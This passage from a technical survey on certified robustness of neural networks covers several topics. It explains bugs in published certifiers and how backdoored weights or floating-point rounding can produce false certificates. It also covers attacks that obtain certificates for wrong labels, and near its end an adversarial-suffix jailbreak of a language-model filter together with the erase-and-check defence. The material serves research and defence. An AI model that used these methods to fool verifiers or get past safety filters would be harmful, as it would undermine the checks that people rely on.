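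Choosing the best seed is not a dependable remedy. The seed study split its 100 images into halves and compared how the networks did on each. The correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars photographs.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Brau and colleagues write that Lipschitz networks have narrowed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the gap has narrowed at small L2 radii but not at the larger radii that RobustBench uses.

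| CIFAR-10 | Earlier: certified, attacked | Gap | Latest: certified, attacked | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 36/255 (0.14), from 2021 | 62.6%, at least 82.3% | at least 19.7 | 81.7%, 85.0–95.5% | 3.3–13.8 |
| L2 0.5, from 2019 | 58%, 69.2% | 11 | 65.5%, 85.0% | 19.5 |
| L-infinity 8/255, from 2019 | 35.3%, 59.5% | 24.2 | 40.4%, 73.7% | 33.3 |

RobustBench doesn't test at 36/255, so the first row's figures for accuracy under attack are limits derived from the leaders at L2 0.5. Even with those limits, the gap to the leading network has clearly shrunk. At L2 0.5, certified accuracy improved by about 7 points and accuracy under attack by about 16.

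The certified accuracy given earlier for L-infinity 8/255 comes from interval training, a 2018 method, with *CTBENCH*'s later tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found that methods based on interval bounds have made only marginal progress at this radius since 2018. Accuracy under attack rose by 14 points between 2019 and 2024.

At L-infinity 2/255, certified accuracy has risen from 53.9% in 2018 to 66.0%. The gap has probably narrowed, but this can't be confirmed because RobustBench doesn't list accuracy under attack at that radius. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under attack has risen from 29.2% in 2019 to 59.7%, but there is still no certified result to compare it with.

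## Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be false because the theorem behind it is wrong, because the program that computes it has a bug, or because the computer rounds numbers that the theorem treats as exact. The cascades of certified networks described earlier relied on a wrong theorem. A certificate from randomized smoothing can also be false because of an unlucky random sample, and the user accepts a small probability of this in advance.

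### Bugs in a published certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo, which uses the margin and a Lipschitz constant to certify predictions.

To exploit the most serious flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel, so the network's sensitivity stayed the same, but the code's estimate of its Lipschitz constant became far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

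The fault was in a step that rescales a vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. If the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, it shrinks at every repetition, and the estimate shrinks with it.

Another flaw was that when an input gave all classes exactly the same score, the code certified the prediction at every radius, even though the input was on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw was a rounding error that made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights were extremely small, so the code again certified every radius.

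### Estimating a norm from below or from above

Even without bugs, the usual way to compute a layer's norm can make the certified radius too large. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current v. M stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. An underestimated norm can make the computed Lipschitz constant too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

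Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the norm each time. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never below that matrix's true norm. It then takes the square root n more times to undo the squaring.

For example, suppose a network has a single layer, which doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The layer's norm is 2, so with a margin of 1 the correct radius is 0.5. In this example, power iteration starts from (1, 1).

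| Steps | Power iteration: norm | Radius | Gram iteration: norm | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.581 | 0.632 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 0.511 | 2.031 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.501 | 2.001 | 0.500 (rounded up) |

Tobler and colleagues built their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and never underestimates a square root. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

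On three networks trained with GloRo, the Dafny certifier certified only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than the original code, so the flaws probably inflated results only slightly for networks trained in good faith. But the Dafny proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers.

### Networks that round

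Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32 bits, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate certificates. They darkened images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just certify them. Then they took a nearly misclassified input within the certified distance of each image and made tiny random changes to it. They tested 64 images on five CPU and GPU implementations of the same network and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the implementation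 using the Winograd method, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors.

Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed would make such cases rarer, but Jia and Rinard warn that it would not rule them out, since an attacker who chooses the weights can magnify the rounding errors. Rounding in the certifier's own calculations can also make the radius too large, so *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) recommends using interval arithmetic for them.

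Zombori and colleagues went further in 2021 by giving a network a hidden backdoor designed to cause numerical errors in a verifier's optimisation solver. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents backdoors that respond instead to the computer running the network. One uses a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, so its output depends on the number format. The network classified 98.11% of MNIST images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. Another backdoor depends on the order of addition. With the same software and graphics processor, accuracy was 98.11% when images were processed in batches of ten and 0.11% when they were processed one at a time.

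All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested caught that second backdoor but missed the one based on number format. They also all missed a harder order-based backdoor, though it did not activate in any of the eight environments tried. The verifiers had correctly analysed the network as mathematically defined, but the deployed program computed something else. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation would be sound for a deployed network if it used the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as that network.

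### Does the slack in Lipschitz certificates absorb rounding?

Lipschitz certificates usually understate the true distance to the decision boundary, which might leave enough room for rounding errors. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, expected these errors to be very small in networks with a small Lipschitz constant, which keeps them from growing. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the idea on the Dafny certifier and its three networks.

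A search close to the decision boundary found 30 false certificates for each of these networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Murray then attacked every certified test image at the usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, using only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. This search found no false certificates. It was not exhaustive, but it suggests that rounding is a negligible risk for normally trained networks of this kind using 32-bit arithmetic.

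The result changes if an attacker can edit the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because adding a fixed number doesn't affect how sensitive the network is to its input. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 0.30 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125. Further errors build up as the output layer multiplies and adds these large numbers.

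The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of those. With somewhat larger constants, the attack refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true number of wrong certificates may be higher. So a small Lipschitz constant does not keep rounding errors small, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered network from the original.

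### A separate allowance for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant L for the exact network and adds two error terms. The new check for radius ε is

computed margin > L·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

E_centre is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at the received input x, and E_ball is an upper bound on that error at every input in the ball. The exact margin at x is therefore at least the computed margin minus E_centre. Moving to another input x′ in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε, and rounding lowers the computed margin there by at most E_ball more. So if the computed margin at x is greater than E_centre + L·ε + E_ball, the deployed network gives the same answer at x′ as at x.

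The error limits grow from layer to layer because each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its norm, and then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its inputs. The method also checks that no value becomes too large to store. The error formula holds for any order of addition, so it addresses one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited, at least for fully connected layers computed in the standard way.

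The table shows the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64 bits to measure the rounding error more closely.

| Task and L2 radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
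| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| Particle collisions, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses by far the most. The 62-class network has the same hidden layers but loses less than a point. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The input vector is about 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long on the 62-class task.

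The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks. It did not reduce certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit result matters for larger models such as LipNeXt, which can train in a 16-bit format. If such a model also runs in 16 bits after deployment, a certificate that ignores rounding assumes, without a test, that rounding errors do not invalidate it.

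Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proven allowance for rounding errors. This cut the preparation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier is ordinary Python code that has not been proven correct. The Dafny certifier's code has been proven correct, but it makes no allowance for rounding in the network.

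### Rounding and noise in randomized smoothing

Smoothing proofs rely on noisy copies of two nearby inputs looking much alike, but rounding can make them distinguishable. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a single number x that checks whether subtracting a = 210/255 and adding it back returns exactly x. Nearly every noisy copy of a passes, because adding the noise to a has already rounded the result in a compatible way. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a. The point 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier gave the other answer there.

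The trick also works on images. Voráček and Hein proved that there is a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier to fake certificates on a known test set. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in the ordinary networks they tested.

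One remedy is to round each noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness values. The program draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and precisely calculated probabilities, so it never adds noise in floating point. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The time per image rises from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds if the program reuses one set of noise for all images, and to 31.70 seconds if it draws new noise for each image.

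An attacker can also target the random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks that replace the noise distribution by tampering with the random number generator. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings.

### One failure in a thousand, many times over

Smoothing usually allows a failure probability of up to 0.001 per input. Over 10,000 test images, that means up to ten failures on average, which could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average and hardly affects a comparison between methods. But the chance that at least one certificate fails can be as high as 63% for just 1,000 images with independent noise.

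False certificates should be rarer than these figures suggest. When the estimated lower limit on the vote share is too high, it is usually only slightly so, and most classifiers are more robust than the theorem's worst case.

Dividing each certificate's allowed failure probability by 10,000 ensures that all 10,000 certificates are correct with at least 99.9% probability. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. A public service needs a similar precaution, because an attacker can submit thousands of unsafe inputs and wait for one to receive a false certificate.

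Reusing noise doesn't change the average number of failures, but one unlucky set of noise can affect many images, so failures may occur together. It is also dangerous if an attacker learns the noise used in a live system, because they could choose an input to suit it, and the 0.001 limit applies only to inputs chosen independently of the noise.

### What to check before trusting a certificate

- Attack the certified inputs, using the program that will actually run. One adversarial example inside a certified ball proves that something is wrong. This simple test exposed both the cascades and the GloRo code.
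- Find out who trained the network. Rounding is unlikely to matter for an ordinary 32-bit network at the radii above, but anyone who accepts weights from a stranger needs a certificate that allows for rounding.
- Compare the certified network with the deployed one, including the number format, software, hardware and batch size. Converting a network to 16 bits after certification invalidates the analysis.
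- For a Lipschitz certificate, ask whether the program computes the norms from above. Power iteration is fine for training, but the final certificate needs an upper bound.
- For smoothing, ask for the failure probability, the number of inputs it has to cover and the source of the random numbers.

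## Does a norm ball describe the changes that matter?

Most of the certificates described so far assume that a norm limits the attacker's changes, and voting over image bands assumes that the changes stay within a patch. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers rarely face a limit like the norm. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

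A norm can also overstate a change. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change in every Lp norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which used adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. When they altered only background pixels and left the digit readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Randomly drawn lines across the digit fooled it after a median of six tries. The defence had no certificates, and one at radius 0.3 wouldn't have covered these changes.

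An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, and certified training makes such errors more common. Whether certified training is still worthwhile depends on how often attackers alter images. Suppose every altered image fools the standard network in *CTBENCH*, which classifies 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. AD-CERT trained at 8/255 has 53.7% accuracy on clean images and 36.7% under attack, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about half of the inputs. At 2/255 the threshold is about 15%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, though an error that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than an accidental one.

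### The case for a small, precise guarantee

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm certificates as a minimal requirement. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a system that fails on small changes isn't secure. This argument is strongest when the attacker controls the pixel values directly, as with an uploaded file. It is weaker when the image comes from a camera, since someone who tampers with a road sign can't set each pixel.

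They also argue that nobody can formally specify the set of all images that look alike to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A norm ball describes similarity poorly, but a proof can cover it. Gilmer and colleagues had found that robustness to small changes did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which it sometimes did, and point out that methods developed for norm balls also help certify robustness to rotations and other changes.

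### Certified but wrong

An attacker who isn't limited to changes within the certified radius can obtain a certificate for the wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) did this with the Shadow Attack, which searches for a large change that still looks natural. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average changes in any colour channel, and differences between the channels. The result resembles soft shadows and highlights. Against randomized smoothing, the attack looks for a change that makes the network give the same wrong label to as many noisy copies of the image as possible.

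The table shows the average certified L2 radius for unaltered images and for attacked images with wrong labels.

| Images | Noise σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels of attacked images had larger certified radii on average than the labels of unaltered images. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was small. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

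Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. For the larger networks at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, about 50% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, while 46% of unaltered images received one for the correct label. At 8/255 the figures were 33% and 29%. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 15% at 2/255, which doesn't match its table.

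None of this contradicts a theorem. The linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, answers A at (2, 1) with a certified L2 radius of 1. If an attacker moves the input 3 units straight across the boundary, to (0.2, −1.4), the classifier answers B with a certified radius of 2. Both certificates are true. Two certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the attacker must move the input by at least the sum of the two radii.

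For a CIFAR-10 image with the average radii at σ = 0.5, that minimum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Changing every value by about 5 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale covers this distance. The certified radii are so small that many larger changes are still easy to overlook.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker narrow the search for adversarial examples by revealing where none exist. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

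### When the true class changes inside the ball

A certified radius can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people saw a different digit while the classifier kept its original answer. A certificate that covers such a change guarantees that the classifier mislabels the altered image.

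One study tested a published network with 87% certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. At this radius, a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 and the black background can brighten from 0 to 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, an automated search found a similar image of a different digit and changed the test digit towards it within the radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

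At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The network still gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples. It agreed with the people on 63% of the automated examples and only 12% of the handmade ones.

The problem also occurs at 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST, where the automated search changed the label that people gave for 21 of 100 digits. Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.0% certified accuracy at the same radius. If those 100 digits are typical, at least 15% of the test images must be both certified and within 0.3 of an image that shows a different digit. The network must misclassify that second image, because it is certified to give both images the same label. At 0.5 the benchmark would be meaningless. A grey image with every value at 0.5 is within that distance of every possible image, so no classifier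 could be robust on digits of two different classes.

For photographs, the usual radii are smaller, and changes within them seem to alter what people see less often. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes of only 8/255 make a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable or similar to something else.

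Choosing a better distance won't fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, one could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

### Certifying a range of angles

For a rotation, the certificate can replace the radius with a range of angles and prove that the prediction stays the same for every angle θ in that range. The only unknown is θ, rather than thousands of pixel values, so splitting the range into small pieces is practical.

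*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Super-DeepG. For each pixel, the method finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's value as the angle changes and another that stays above it. To find the lower line, it rotates the image to a few sample angles and fits a line below the sampled values. The pixel's value could still fall below this line between samples, so the method calculates the most that the gap between the value and the line can change per degree and lowers the line accordingly. If that limit is 0.2 per degree and the method checks the middle of every 0.01-degree interval, it has to allow for a further drop of at most 0.001. CROWN then uses the lines to bound the network's outputs.

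Smaller pieces make the lines fit better. On MNIST, splitting the range from −30° to 30° into 6° pieces certified 86% of images, while 1° pieces certified 98%. This took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for the earlier DeepG, though DeepG ran without a graphics processor.

*TSS*, by Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), uses randomized smoothing instead. For brightness, it adds one random shift to all the pixels in each copy of the image. Two shifts in a row add up to a single shift, so the smoothing theorem applies directly to the brightness setting. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of σ = 0.3 and the predicted class wins 95% of the vote, the prediction holds for any shift of up to 0.49. The guarantee assumes that no pixel values are cut off at black or white, as they would be in an ordinary image file.

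Rotating an image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. *TSS* instead rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and computes an L2 certificate at each. It then proves that every rotation in between lies within the certified distance of one of these images. This uses norm-ball certificates to prove a guarantee about rotations, the kind of use that Mangal and colleagues suggest.

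| Change | Method | Images | Range | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | Super-DeepG | MNIST | ±30° | 98% |
| Rotation | Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65% |
| Rotation | Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | ±5° | 18% |
| Rotation | *TSS* | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% |
| Rotation | *TSS* | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% |
| Scaling | *TSS* | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% |
| Brightness | *TSS* | ImageNet | ±40% | 70.0% |

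Super-DeepG's figures come from 100 images per dataset, and its certificates are deterministic. The figures for *TSS* come from 500 images, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Certifying an ImageNet image with *TSS* took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

The brightness result clearly improves on an undefended ImageNet network, whose accuracy fell to 18.4% under attack. The benefit is much smaller for rotation, partly because *TSS* lowers ordinary accuracy. Under rotation attacks, the undefended network kept 37.0% accuracy and the *TSS* network 37.8%.

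Moving the camera is harder to certify than rotating a flat picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested existing networks against changes of perspective. For camera movements of up to 5° on CIFAR-10, it proved 69% of cases robust when the camera rolled, but only 10% when it tilted up or down and 7% when it turned left or right. For German traffic signs, it proved no cases robust under any of the six camera movements tested, but 178 of those checks ran out of time, so some of the cases may still be robust.

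### Certifying a share of the pixels

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. Requiring every label to stay constant would be too strict, because a single pixel whose label might change would prevent certification. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) keeps the L2 ball for the input but certifies the share of pixels that stay correct.

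When a network classifies each pixel and has a fixed Lipschitz constant, each pixel has its own radius, calculated from its margin. The constant limits the combined change in all the pixels' scores, so an attacker can't change every pixel's scores by the maximum amount at once. An attacker can change the predicted classes of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most the square of the attack radius.

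Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.3, and the attack radius is 0.1. The squares of the first two radii add up to 0.01, the square of the attack radius, so at least two pixels stay correct. Judging each pixel separately would guarantee only the last one. The program sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many it can include before the sum of their squared radii exceeds the squared attack radius, which takes little time.

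On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the method certified 81.8% of pixels at radius 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing reached 83.1% and 84.8% in tests on 100 images, but took about a minute per image. These radii are very small for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A radius of 0.1 covers changing a single value by 25 brightness steps, but not changing every value by a fiftieth of a step.

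The same calculation can certify how much of an object a network might miss. Massena and colleagues proved that an attack of radius 0.1 on endoscopy images of polyps could make the network miss at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels, which is too weak a guarantee to be of much use to a surgeon.

### Text and language models

Adding a space at the start of a message moves every later character by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences throughout. The Levenshtein distance between the two messages is only one, because it counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Huang and colleagues developed certificates for edit distance in 2023, according to Cullen and colleagues, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified text classifiers under Levenshtein distance in 2025.

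A Lipschitz constant also works for edit distance. If no single edit can change the margin by more than 0.4, an input with a margin of 1 is safe against any two edits. For very short distances, a program can check every possible edit. A text of 100 characters, made of 26 letters and spaces, has about 5,300 neighbours at distance 1, but millions at distance 2.

A language model that writes free text has no single label to keep constant, so a certificate has to make a narrower claim. One possible claim is that a filter will still block a harmful request after an attacker adds text to it. Mangal and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that got ChatGPT to answer such a request by adding a string of gibberish. Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called erase-and-check in the same year. Suppose the attacker can add up to 20 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, to the end of a request.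 The filter checks the message as received and again with the last 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens removed, and blocks it if any version looks harmful. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that as harmful, it will block the message whichever tokens the attacker added.

The proof works for a filter of any size, because it doesn't depend on how the filter computes its answer. But if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for a received message of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. Each extra check is another chance to block a harmless message by mistake. If the attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, deleting tokens doesn't recover the original and the guarantee no longer applies.

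Proofs about the computations inside a transformer are still limited to much smaller networks, such as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, which had at most 76,000 parameters. The certified radii of the prompt-injection detectors described earlier don't cover edits to a prompt. For a model that takes both an image and text, randomized smoothing can certify the image input if the model chooses from a fixed list of answers, but the certificate holds only if the text stays the same.
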